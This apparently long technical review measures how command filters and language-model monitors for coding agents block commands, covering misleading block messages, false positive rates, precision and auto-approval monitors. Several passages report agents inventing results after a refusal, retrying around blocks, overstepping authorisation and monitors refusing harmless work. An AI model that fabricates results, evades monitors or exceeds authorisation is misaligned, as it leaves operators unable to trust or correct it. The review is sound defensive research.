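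A bug report that includes both the command and the filter's exact message can prove that the stated reason was false, since readers can compare the two. If the filter's code is public, as it was for Phantom and RactoGateway, they can also trace how the error arose. Without the code, the reporter's diagnosis is a guess. Even a developer who has the code can get the cause wrong, as the colour-code search suggests.

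Bug reports can't show how often filters give false reasons, because they don't count the commands that the filter handled correctly and most users who run into an error never report it. AndersHeie called the warning's false positive rate "very high", arguing that it flagged safe commands far more often than real attacks. Strictly, that describes low precision rather than a high false positive rate, and the issue gives no counts for either measure.

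Bug reports probably also over-represent false positives, because a user whose harmless command fails has a reason to complain. If the filter rightly stops a dangerous command but gives the wrong reason, the user may be grateful for the block and never examine the message, and users who believe the false reason won't report it.

### What a false reason does to the operator and the agent

An operator who believes a false reason may look for a danger that isn't there. RactoGateway's message about the audit-log query suggests that the agent tried to delete something. A careful operator might check the database for missing rows, reread the agent's earlier queries, or take away its access, even though nothing was wrong with the query.

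An agent that believes the message might try to correct the supposed mistake by resubmitting the query with small changes, or by downloading the whole log and picking out the deletions itself. It could also give up and report that its attempt to write to the database had failed. The operator would then get the false reason from the agent, possibly without seeing the query. Phantom's reporter described another response, in which the agent began to write vaguely about forbidden commands.

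Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives agents false reasons for blocked commands and measures what they do next. Several similar studies from 2026 suggest that the wording of a refusal affects how agents respond.

Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the violated rule and added a hint. They ran five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters on simulated retail, airline and telephone-service tasks.

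| | Bare denial | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions denied | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked calls per denied action | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Denied actions later completed properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |

Agents given the reason repeated themselves less and more often met the missing requirement, for example by asking the customer to confirm. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasons came from the rule that had failed, so the experiment shows the value of accurate reasons but does not measure how much harm false ones do.

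Xu and Wu tested wrong information, but only in advice that followed a true statement of the cause. They made tool calls fail in 168 scenarios and varied the error message shown to five OpenAI models. When a login had expired, the agents completed 82% of tasks if the message stated only the cause, but 45% if it also included an instruction to run a terminal command, which they could not do. GPT-6 Astra's completion rate fell from 75% to 6%. The model usually stopped and left the user to fix the login, although it had a login tool that would have worked.

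Wrong advice didn't always lower the success rate. When the message for an expired login told the agent to call an irrelevant but available tool, success stayed at 81%. For mistakes visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing argument, the wording made almost no difference. It mattered more when the agent had to rely on the message to know what had gone wrong. This is often the case when a filter blocks a command, because the agent can't see the rules.

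Even a true reason can make an agent stop too soon. In the scenarios with a rate limit (a cap on how often a tool may be called), repeating the call would have worked immediately. The agents recovered in 59% of trials when told only "Operation failed", but in 5% when told about the limit. A false reason that sounds final might also make an agent give up on a task it could have completed.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied refusals from a search tool. When the collection held no answer to a question, the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results. In 57% of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it didn't know, compared with 28% when the tool returned irrelevant passages instead. The figure was 81% when the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message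 and answered from memory.

The researchers also tried automatic detectors, which sometimes refused a question the collection could answer, making the message false. With one of these detectors, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on one set of answerable questions fell from 32.0% to 28.3%. The tool both withheld the search results and gave the false message, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Agents may also give a refusal more weight than their own instructions. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), researchers asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice refusing them access. Some Claude Code agents had been told that the owner had authorised the check, but they treated the notice as more authoritative and stopped. If such a notice were wrong, an agent might still trust it over the operator's true statement.

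Other agents keep trying after a denial. *Permission Denied* (2026) measured coding agents on tightly restricted computers. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 network denials, which the study attributes mostly to persistence. Runs that lacked some system privilege averaged 1.4 privilege denials.

An agent can also hide a refusal from the operator. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked two Qwen models to fetch data from a service that refused them access. Qwen3-32B wrote a file of invented results in three of its six runs, and the smaller Qwen3-8B did so in a third of its runs. The researchers then repeated the error in a note, adding that retrying couldn't help and that the agent should inform the user. In all 12 runs with the note, the agent made one request, reported the problem and invented nothing. The change was large, though the sample was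 small. The same note would be harmful after a mistaken refusal that the agent could have resolved, and Woo and colleagues consider wrong guidance riskier than missing guidance.

### Messages that an operator can check

The simplest fix is to report what the filter found. The table shows how RactoGateway's message could change for the audit-log query. The last three wordings are invented examples, and each builds on the one before.

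| Change | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | Generated SQL contains a disallowed write operation: 'DELETE' |
| Quote the matched text and its surroundings | Found DELETE in `action = 'DELETE'` |
| Name the rule | Rule "read-only keywords" found DELETE in `action = 'DELETE'` |
| State what the filter didn't check | Rule "read-only keywords" found DELETE in `action = 'DELETE'`. The guard did not check whether the query changes data. |

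An operator who knows SQL can tell from the second message that DELETE is a search term. CC Safety Net and dcg print the whole blocked command, which is enough when the command is short. In a heredoc of several hundred lines, the operator also needs to know where the match is.

When a refusal names the rule behind it, the operator knows what to change, which isn't otherwise obvious in a system with several layers. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes refusals by deny rules, protected paths and the sandbox (which limits what a command can reach) from refusals by hooks and automatic checkers. In dcg, an operator can also use a rule's name to exempt that rule alone. An exception for `core.git:reset-hard` is far narrower than the `Bash(*)` workaround.

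Small differences in wording affect whether a fixed reason stays true. According to CC Safety Net's manual, `git reset --hard` "destroys all uncommitted changes" and `git reset --merge` "can lose uncommitted changes". In a repository with no uncommitted changes, the first description is misleading, but the second still correctly describes a risk of the command. For deletions whose targets come from another program's output, the manual's reason is that the targets are unpredictable, which is true given the information the filter has. However, cautious wording gives the operator less information about the particular command.

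A filter can also disclose its own failures. dcg normally allows a command it can't analyse, but its strict setting blocks such commands and, according to docs.rs, explains why the analysis failed. Daniel Vaughan's *Destructive Command Defence in Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated Codex on 16 July 2026 to give clearer reasons for rejected commands.

dcg and CC Safety Net can both produce a trace, a step-by-step record of how the filter reached its verdict. In dcg, the operator runs `dcg explain` followed by the command in quotation marks, and dcg analyses the command without running it. In the manual's sample trace for `git reset --hard HEAD`, the command contains "git", so dcg passes it to the full check. The command matches no safe pattern and then matches the rule `reset-hard`. CC Safety Net's version also lets the operator specify a folder, which matters because the filter treats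 deletions inside the current folder differently from those outside it.

A trace would have shown which check failed for the colour-code search, but it can't show whether a reason about the command's effect is true. dcg copies its reason from the rule, so its trace for `git reset --hard` would include the usual sentence about destroying uncommitted edits even in a repository that has none.

The advice in an error message needs the same care as the reason. Xu and Wu had a small model delete the suggested next steps from error messages before the agents read them. This raised success from 45% to 82% for expired logins where the message suggested the unusable terminal command. Deleting correct advice would remove help if the agent couldn't have worked out the repair alone, as with a missing permission.

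Designers disagree about how much of a filter's explanation the agent should see. *KAIJU* (2026) argues for giving the model only a generic error, so that it can't learn the filter's rules from refusals. Sankar and colleagues' results suggest that this leads agents to repeat calls and abandon tasks. When dcg blocks a command in Codex, it sends the model the reason but leaves out the commands for creating an exception.

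## Benchmark error rates and the rarity of dangerous commands

A benchmark can provide an error rate, unlike bug reports, because its makers label every command as dangerous or safe before the filters are tested. One of the most detailed benchmarks comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested their own filter, CARE, against ten others in July 2026. Their main test has 549 shell commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe.

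Most of the dangerous commands come from two public collections: 137 from Atomic Red Team, which imitates real attackers' techniques, and 71 from RedCode-Exec, a set of attacks for testing coding agents. The researchers chose the other 12. Of the safe commands, 299 come from NL2Bash, a 2018 collection that pairs English descriptions with matching shell commands, and 30 are routine developer commands such as `pip install -r requirements.txt`. The researchers tuned CARE on 1,313 other commands from the same sources. They kept all variants of a template in either the tuning set or the test set, so CARE wasn't tested on near-copies of commands it had been tuned on.

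### How CARE scores a command

CARE first rewrites the command in a standard form and parses it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1:

- The action score depends on what kind of program runs. `ls` and `cat` score 0, copying a file scores 0.15, and fetching something over the network scores 0.40.
- The path score depends on which files the command touches and how. Reading an ordinary system file scores 0.10, and changing it scores 0.70.
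- The pattern score comes from a list of 139 risky patterns, weighted by how well documented each one is.
- The structure score reflects how the command is put together. An ordinary pipe scores 0.05, and a pipe into a shell or other interpreter scores 1.

The total is 0.3 × action + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure. CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence, such as a write to a protected folder, is strong enough, and otherwise sends it to a language model.

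For example, `rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/` copies a finished build to another computer. It scores 0.40 for action, 0.75 for pattern and 0 for the rest, for a total of 0.345. That is just under the limit for an automatic block, so CARE passed the command to the language model, which classified it as safe.

In the main test, 117 commands fell in the middle band and 23 of them reached the language model. It cleared three, all harmless uses of `rsync`, and this cut CARE's false positives from six to three.

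### Results on the main test

The table lists the filters by the number of safe commands they flagged. The counts follow from the percentages that Liu and colleagues report.

| Filter | How it decides | Dangerous commands flagged | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 22 text patterns | 38 (17.27%) | 0 (0.00%) |
| ClawGuardSim | rules modelled on a published guard | 54 (24.55%) | 1 (0.30%) |
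| OpenClaw4Layer | four layers of rules | 126 (57.27%) | 1 (0.30%) |
| CARE | scores, then a language model | 167 (75.91%) | 3 (0.91%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | content-safety model | 87 (39.55%) | 4 (1.22%) |
| CARE without its language model | scores only | 167 (75.91%) | 6 (1.82%) |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | content-safety model | 66 (30.00%) | 6 (1.82%) |
| NeMo Guardrails | general model in a guardrail framework | 128 (58.18%) | 25 (7.60%) |
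| LLM judge | general model with a list of threats | 148 (67.27%) | 37 (11.25%) |
| PromptOnly | general model with a brief safety instruction | 139 (63.18%) | 56 (17.02%) |
| Granite Guardian | content-safety model | 181 (82.27%) | 151 (45.90%) |

The regex filter's detection rate is low partly because its rules target destructive commands and data theft. It caught 13 of the 26 destructive commands, but only one of the 80 that reached outside the agent's working folder.

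The 11.25% is a poor guide to language-model monitors in general. The models tested were small open ones, far weaker than the strongest of 2026. The LLM judge, Qwen3-Coder-30B, had to answer "SAFE" or "DANGEROUS" without any reasoning. Granite Guardian is a two-billion-parameter model designed to check text for harmful content. None of the models saw the operator's request, which the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode can take into account.

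### What zero false positives means

The regex filter produced no false positives on 329 safe commands, but it could still produce some on others. If its true false positive rate is F, and the commands are independent random draws, the chance of seeing no false positives is (1 − F)^329. This falls to 5% when F is about 0.9%, so the test rules out only higher rates at 95% confidence. CARE's measured rate is also 0.9%, and the difference between its three false positives and the regex filter's zero could easily be luck. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the same formula to operators' approvals and calculate that ten clean approvals in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

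The regex filter did make mistakes on other harmless commands. In a separate test with 300 everyday tasks, it blocked three commands, or 1%. Liu and colleagues also assembled a pool of 547 safe commands from NL2Bash, including 170 that contain dangerous-looking words. One of these is `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, which deletes temporary files. The researchers drew three samples from the pool, and each filter's false positive rates were:

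| Filter | Main test (329) | Sample of 69 | Sample of 250 | Sample of 123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.2% | 5.8% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| CARE | 0.9% | 13.0% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| LLM judge | 11.2% | 23.2% | 25.2% | 22.0% |
| Granite Guardian | 45.9% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 56.9% |

CARE's false positive rate was 9 to 14 times as high as in the main test. CARE also no longer outperformed Llama Guard 3, which flagged fewer safe commands in all three samples.

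Liu and colleagues do not give a separate false positive rate for the 170 commands with dangerous-looking words, which make up 31% of the pool. If these commands made up the same share of each sample and accounted for all of CARE's false positives, CARE would have blocked between 26% and 42% of them. The true figure is lower if some of the false positives were plainer commands.

Even these commands differ from the ones in the bug reports. The `find` command does delete files, and it counts as safe because someone would want them deleted, whereas Phantom's filter blocked sentences that only mentioned a forbidden command. None of the safe examples that Liu and colleagues print is like that, and NL2Bash predates the coding agents that write notes and commit messages through the shell. The regex filter's near-perfect record is therefore almost no evidence of how it would treat quoted text.

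Quoted text still causes false positives in real use. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) studied six weeks of agents' work on a personal repository protected by a regular-expression filter. The filter blocked a harmless documentation edit because a commit message or search string quoted a forbidden command, and the same error recurred weeks later. Taneja and Weber found a similar error in their own product, which classified a heredoc as a destructive command because of the text it was writing to a file.

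### Blocks over several turns

A false positive can do more harm when the agent keeps trying. Liu and colleagues gave an agent the 300 everyday tasks, such as counting the different browsers in a web server's log. They ran the tasks once with a single attempt and once with up to five turns.

| Filter | Blocks, single attempt | Blocks, up to five turns | Tasks completed, up to five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
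| None | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| CARE | 1 | 4 | 65.3% |
| Regex | 3 | 5 | 63.7% |
| LLM judge | 44 | 176 | 57.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 131 | 529 | 49.3% |

With the LLM judge, blocks quadrupled even though the agent averaged only 2.1 turns per task, compared with 1.7 without a filter. Assuming one command per turn, the judge blocked 28% of commands, up from 15% with a single attempt. Most likely, the agent responded to a block with a similar command, which the judge also blocked.

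Real sessions are often much longer than five turns. If false positives were independent, then at CARE's rate of 0.91%, a session with 20 harmless commands would have a 17% chance of at least one false positive, and a session with 100 would have a 60% chance. False positives seem to cluster, so the true chances are probably lower, but an affected session would have more than one.

### From error rates to precision

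An operator sees only the commands that the filter flags, so precision matters more to the operator than the false positive rate. Precision depends on three quantities: the share of all commands that are dangerous (p), the share of dangerous commands that the filter flags (D), and the false positive rate (F). A share pD of all commands is both dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − p)F is harmless and flagged. Dividing the dangerous flags by all flags gives Bayes' rule for precision:

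precision = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent runs 100,000 commands, CARE would flag 76 of the 100 dangerous commands and 911 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision would be 76 out of 987, or 7.7%. The LLM judge would flag 67 dangerous commands and about 11,200 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.6%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. In the paper's example, a small installation produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from break-ins. Even if the software flags all 20, only two-thirds of its alarms are real when it also flags 1 in 100,000 harmless entries. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless entries, about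 2% of its alarms are real.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems far more than the detection rate does. The same is true of CARE in the example above, where catching every dangerous command would raise precision only from 7.7% to 9.9%, while halving the false positive rate would raise precision to 14.3%.

The next table applies the formula to other shares of dangerous commands.

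| Share of commands that are dangerous | CARE | LLM judge | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the main test) | 98% | 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% | 40% | 17% |
| 1% | 46% | 5.7% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.02% |

Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of commands are dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would stop about 76 dangerous ones, miss 24 and wrongly block about 90 safe ones.

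Filters can be compared by the ratio D/F, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous. The ratio is about 83 for CARE, 6 for the LLM judge and 1.8 for Granite Guardian. If the odds before a flag are 1 to 999, even a command flagged by CARE is much more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

These precision figures are uncertain. Three false positives in 329 commands are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.6%, which puts CARE's precision at one dangerous command in 1,000 between about 3% and 29%. The range is wider for the regex filter, whose precision would be 100% if it never flagged a harmless command but 1.9% if it flagged 0.9% of them. The choice of harmless commands matters just as much. With the 11.6% false positive rate from the sample of 250, CARE's precision would be 0.7% instead of 7.7%.

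### How rare dangerous commands are

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption. Liu and colleagues say that public collections of commands can't reveal the true share, and it surely varies with the agent, the task and the definition of "dangerous".

In one study of database agents, the rate of dangerous actions depended heavily on how they were defined. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, had small open models carry out tasks on nine kinds of database. With ordinary default permissions, the agents issued a "destructive statement" in 36% to 62% of trials, depending on the database. But this measure counted almost any deletion or update, including those that the task required. It flagged 90% of the trials that asked for one specific deletion and 72% of those that asked for one specific update. Permanent loss of protected data was much rarer,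 at about 10% of trials. Neither the destructive-statement rate nor the data-loss rate can be used as the share of dangerous commands in everyday work, because most of the tasks contained a deliberate hazard and both rates are for whole trials, which usually include several statements.

Field records could show what share of commands are dangerous, but only if they include the total number of commands and a judgment about each one. In 74 sessions, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's filter blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions and all four force-pushes. The study doesn't report the total number of commands or how many of the 17 blocks the operator wanted, so readers can't calculate the share of dangerous commands or the filter's precision.

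### Other benchmarks with harmless commands

Few benchmarks report how often a filter stops harmless shell or SQL commands. Li's test of five coding agents on harmless read-only commands is an exception. Kaya and colleagues tested two lists of forbidden SQL patterns only on a set of 22 mistakes, so they could measure how many mistakes each list stopped but not how much ordinary work it would block.

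*AgentGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for Claude Code that learns from records of past failures. It counts errors by run instead of by command. Across 300 runs, the guardrail refused harmless work in 58 (19.3%). The completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 49% to 42%, but the share of adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly rose from 25.0% to 62.7%. The 19.3% can't be compared directly with CARE's 0.91%, because a run contains many commands. If each run had ten commands, a false positive rate of about 2% per command would be enough to affect 19% of runs.

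Taneja and Weber decline to give a single false positive rate for their product. In their test, Claude Sonnet 5 installed 53 skills (packages of instructions for agents), and the filter held or blocked 170 commands. Of these, 145 were ordinary shell commands, which the filter holds until the agent has a record of approved runs. An operator who wants to review every command would count none of those 145 holds as false positives, while one who lets ordinary commands run would count them all.

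Their survey of published skills has a similar ambiguity. The filter flagged 705 skills that several security scanners had all rated clean. Taneja and Weber checked 100 of them by hand and found that 92 contained the kind of action the rule describes, usually downloading a program and running it. None of the 92 showed signs of malice. The filter's precision on this sample was 92% by the rule's definition, but zero if only malicious skills count as true positives.

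### Limits of a balanced test set

A test set with roughly equal numbers of dangerous and safe commands is a sensible way to measure detection. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, researchers would have to label about 220,000 commands from ordinary use to find 220 dangerous ones. Balancing the set doesn't distort the detection rate or the false positive rate, because each is calculated within one group. Researchers can also compare filters fairly by running them all on the same balanced set.

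It does distort any measure that combines the two groups. Liu and colleagues rank filters mainly by F1, the harmonic mean of detection rate and precision. In one experiment, they lowered the threshold for flagging a command from 0.15 to 0.10 in the version of CARE without a language model:

| | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands flagged (of 220) | 167 | 213 |
| Safe commands flagged (of 329) | 6 | 76 |
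| F1 on the test | 85.0% | 83.7% |
| Precision if one command in 1,000 is dangerous | 4.0% | 0.4% |

The two thresholds have almost the same F1 score. But an operator would find the lower one far worse, because it would produce more than 200 false positives for every dangerous command it stopped, compared with 24 at the higher threshold.

The test is also too small to measure the false positive rates that matter when dangerous commands are rare. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, CARE's false positive rate would have to be about 0.076%, or one in 1,300 harmless commands, for half of its flags to be correct. Confirming that rate at 95% confidence would take about 3,900 harmless commands with no false positives, 12 times as many harmless commands as the main test contains. The commands would also have to resemble what agents actually run, including commit messages, notes and heredocs.

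Benchmarks of this kind score only the verdict, so a filter could give a false reason for every dangerous command it blocked and still get a perfect score. CARE records which rules and scores led to each decision, but Liu and colleagues didn't check whether those grounds were true of the command.

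## Tests of language-model monitors

The monitors built into current coding agents are given the operator's request, which the language models in Liu and colleagues' test were not. They also handle most approvals in place of the operator, so a false positive is usually reported to the agent, and the operator may not notice it. Claude Code's auto mode is the best documented of these monitors. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, new sessions start in it on every plan from version 2.1.283.

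### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how the program handles an action that the agent proposes:

1. Claude Code applies its deny, ask and allow rules, but ignores allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as `Bash(*)`.
2. Claude Code allows read-only tools and edits to files inside the project without consulting the monitor.
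3. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to the monitor. It answers yes or no to blocking, without any reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the answer is no, the action runs.
4. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, Claude Code returns the denial and a reason to the agent, and tells it to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the operator takes over.

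Suppose an operator asks for a fresh build and the agent proposes `rm -rf dist/ && npm run build`. The fast stage might flag the deletion. The reasoning stage can connect the deletion with the request and allow it, which a text pattern can't do.

The monitor receives the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic, it also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue that the user had already approved an action, which could mislead the monitor. It also removes tool output, since a web page or file can contain instructions from a stranger.

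Anthropic tried other inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the monitor worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. Leaving out the operator's messages along with the prose and outputs produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. With the chosen input, if the agent looks up a job's number and proposes to cancel that job, the monitor can't determine whether the number came from the lookup or the agent made it up.

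### Error rates on Anthropic's own traffic

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
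| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Chance of a false block in 200 harmless calls | almost 100% | 55% |
| Precision if one call in 1,000 is dangerous | 1.1% | 17% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false positives but more than doubles the misses. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate for both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

The 55% is 1 − (1 − 0.004)^200, which assumes that false blocks are independent. An agent can easily make 200 calls in a long session, so a rate of 0.4% means that many long sessions contain a false block. Anthropic argues that this is tolerable because a false block usually leads to one retry, after which the agent finds another way, but it gives no figure for how often that happens.

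The precision of 17% is more than twice what CARE would achieve at the same share of dangerous commands. But the two figures come from different kinds of test, because only Anthropic took its harmless calls from everyday work.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the blocked calls were harmless, or say whether the 10,000 calls included those that Claude Code allows without consulting the monitor. Including those calls would lower the measured false positive rate. In *SWE-BENIGN* (2026), a collection of 4,000 Claude Code calls for measuring monitors' false positives, only 2,110 calls would reach a monitor. If a monitor blocked 40 of them, its false positive rate would be 1.0% of all calls but 1.9% of the calls it reviewed.

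SWE-BENIGN also has a labelling problem. Despite its name, the field for recording whether a call was harmful is still empty in every row. The monitor under study blocked about 1.2% of calls in the data behind the collection, but the makers warn against reading any such figure as a false positive rate for ordinary use. Five people account for 51% of the calls they sampled from.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May contained a denial, but doesn't report how many of the denials were correct. Vorwerck takes the figure as evidence that the monitor is useful. However, if sessions averaged 26 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same 10% without a single correct block.

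### Why AmPermBench found 19.8%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April and found a false positive rate about 50 times as high as Anthropic's. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs on a shared computer cluster, restart services, or delete git branches or stored files. The requests differ in how specific they are, how many targets they cover and whether they concern a test or production system.

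The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 that were safe.

| Task | Safe actions | Blocked | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel jobs | 57 | 6 | 10.5% |
| Delete stored files | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Delete branches | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Restart services | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| All | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

The paper's text gives 29.5% for restarts, apparently because it divides the 13 blocks by all 44 restart actions, including four unsafe ones.

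Most of the gap probably comes from the mix of actions. Anthropic's employees were doing everyday work, while AmPermBench leaves out read-only actions and places the right target among similar ones that the agent must not touch. If auto mode blocked 19.8% of safe actions of this kind and nothing else, such actions would need to make up only 2% of the employees' calls to produce a rate of 0.4%. The two results are therefore compatible, and Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's.

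Some of the 22 blocks may count as false positives in AmPermBench even though Anthropic intended auto mode to make them. The benchmark counts an action as safe if every target matches the ticket, owner and system in the request, whereas auto mode also requires the operator to have authorised the action itself. One request reads "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The benchmark treats this as permission to cancel the job, but a cautious monitor could reasonably require a clearer instruction. Anthropic lists a similar case among those auto mode should block, in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the closest name.

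The benchmark was also written with knowledge of who owns each job, which the monitor usually lacks. An agent usually learns who owns a job from a command's output, and Claude Code withholds that output from the monitor.

The counting method can raise or lower the false-positive rate. When auto mode blocked a restart and the agent tried again, Ji and colleagues counted each attempt, so one misjudged request could add several false positives. With restarts excluded, the monitor still blocked 9 of 71 safe actions, or 12.7%, so retries can't explain most of the gap. But 42 of the 111 safe actions were file edits that the monitor never reviewed. It blocked 22 of the 69 that it did review, or 31.9%.

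The labels seem fairly reliable. Claude Opus, a language model, assigned them by applying the benchmark's rules to each action, and a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. A larger limitation is that the test covers one version of a product that Anthropic has since changed.

### Giving the monitor facts about the machine

By August, Anthropic had begun giving the monitor the repository's git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The status shows whether the reset would discard any edits. Claude Code also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted.

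These changes could reduce false positives, but Anthropic hasn't published a new false positive rate. It reports that misses fell from 12% to 7% on attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research. The announcement's trial with 1,053 testers measured only how often people and auto mode stopped dangerous commands. A monitor can improve on both measures by blocking more.

A test that includes closely matched harmless commands can detect this. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 102 tasks for *Shall We Approve?* in which an operator asks the agent to run a project's own tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a false positive.

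Their own system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the working environment, with no network connection. It then gives a language model a short report of what the command did. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise it restores the earlier state. The researchers varied what the model, GPT-5.6 Luna, received:

| Information given to the model | Safe twins blocked (of 102) |
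|---|---|
| Command only | 53 (52.0%) |
| Full dialogue | 63 (61.8%) |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 63 (61.8%) |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 1 (1.0%) |
| Command and observed effects | 0 |

Showing the model more of the conversation didn't help it determine whether the tool was safe, and made false positives slightly more common. Asking it to predict the effects from the command and the files it refers to didn't help, which Wu and colleagues attribute to predictions being uncertain. The false positive rate fell only when the model had a record of what had actually happened.

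In the related task of code review, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model looking for bugs in finished code raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code.

Auto mode blocked only four of the twins (3.9%) in Wu and colleagues' test, which replaced Anthropic's monitor model with GPT-5.6 Luna and so didn't measure the product as sold. The same model blocked 63 twins when used as the full-dialogue approver in Caper. The two systems gave it different instructions and different parts of the conversation, and these differences evidently affected the false positive rate far more than the choice of model did.

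A monitor can have a low false-positive rate on the harmless twins because it blocks few commands of any kind. Auto mode blocked few of the matching dangerous commands, and the safety model Qwen3Guard had no false positives because it blocked nothing. With the report of observed effects, Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks, so its 1.0% false-positive rate reflects an ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones.

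Running every command in advance has limits. A test run can't undo a message sent to another computer, so Caper disables the network. A program that depends on the time or on chance may also behave differently when it runs again. With the report, the median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it, and the cost per task rose only from $0.017 to $0.019.

### Auto-review and "Approve for me"

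OpenAI's Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without review and consults a monitor only when an action needs to go beyond the sandbox, for example to reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this monitor receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools, both of which Anthropic withholds from its monitor. The Codex monitor can also run read-only checks, but rarely does.

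*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the monitor at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is a false positive rate if the users were right. Some of them had probably approved actions without much thought, so the monitor may have been right to refuse a few of those requests.

The post illustrates the system with 10,000 actions, of which the monitor reviewed 720 and denied seven. The denials were about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. After four of them, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. These outcomes don't establish whether the denials were correct, because an agent can also find another route after a mistaken denial.

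At 0.07% per action, the chance of at least one denial in 200 actions would be about 13%, compared with 55% for auto mode. Much of the difference could come from the sandbox, which lets Codex skip review of commands that Claude Code would send to its monitor, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's monitor judges commands better.

Amazon added a monitor called "Approve for me" to its coding agent, Kiro, in November 2026. The monitor allows an action, blocks it, or asks the user when it is unsure. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes one week of use inside the company. Permission rules settled about 70% of actions, and the monitor reviewed the rest. It sent about 2% of the reviewed actions to the user and blocked under 1%.

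At most about 3% of the reviewed actions, or 0.9% of all actions, could therefore have been false positives, including those held for approval. Giri and Raina don't say how many of them were harmless. Asking for approval makes an error less disruptive, because the operator can approve a harmless command immediately instead of waiting for the agent to find a substitute.

### Do models react to surface words?

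Earlier safety models made mistakes similar to those of keyword filters. *XSTest* (2023), a set of test questions by Röttger and colleagues, includes harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, which some chatbots of the time refused to answer. *InjecGuard* (2024) tested programs that detect hidden instructions in text. Their accuracy fell to around 60%, not far above chance, on harmless sentences containing words typical of such instructions.

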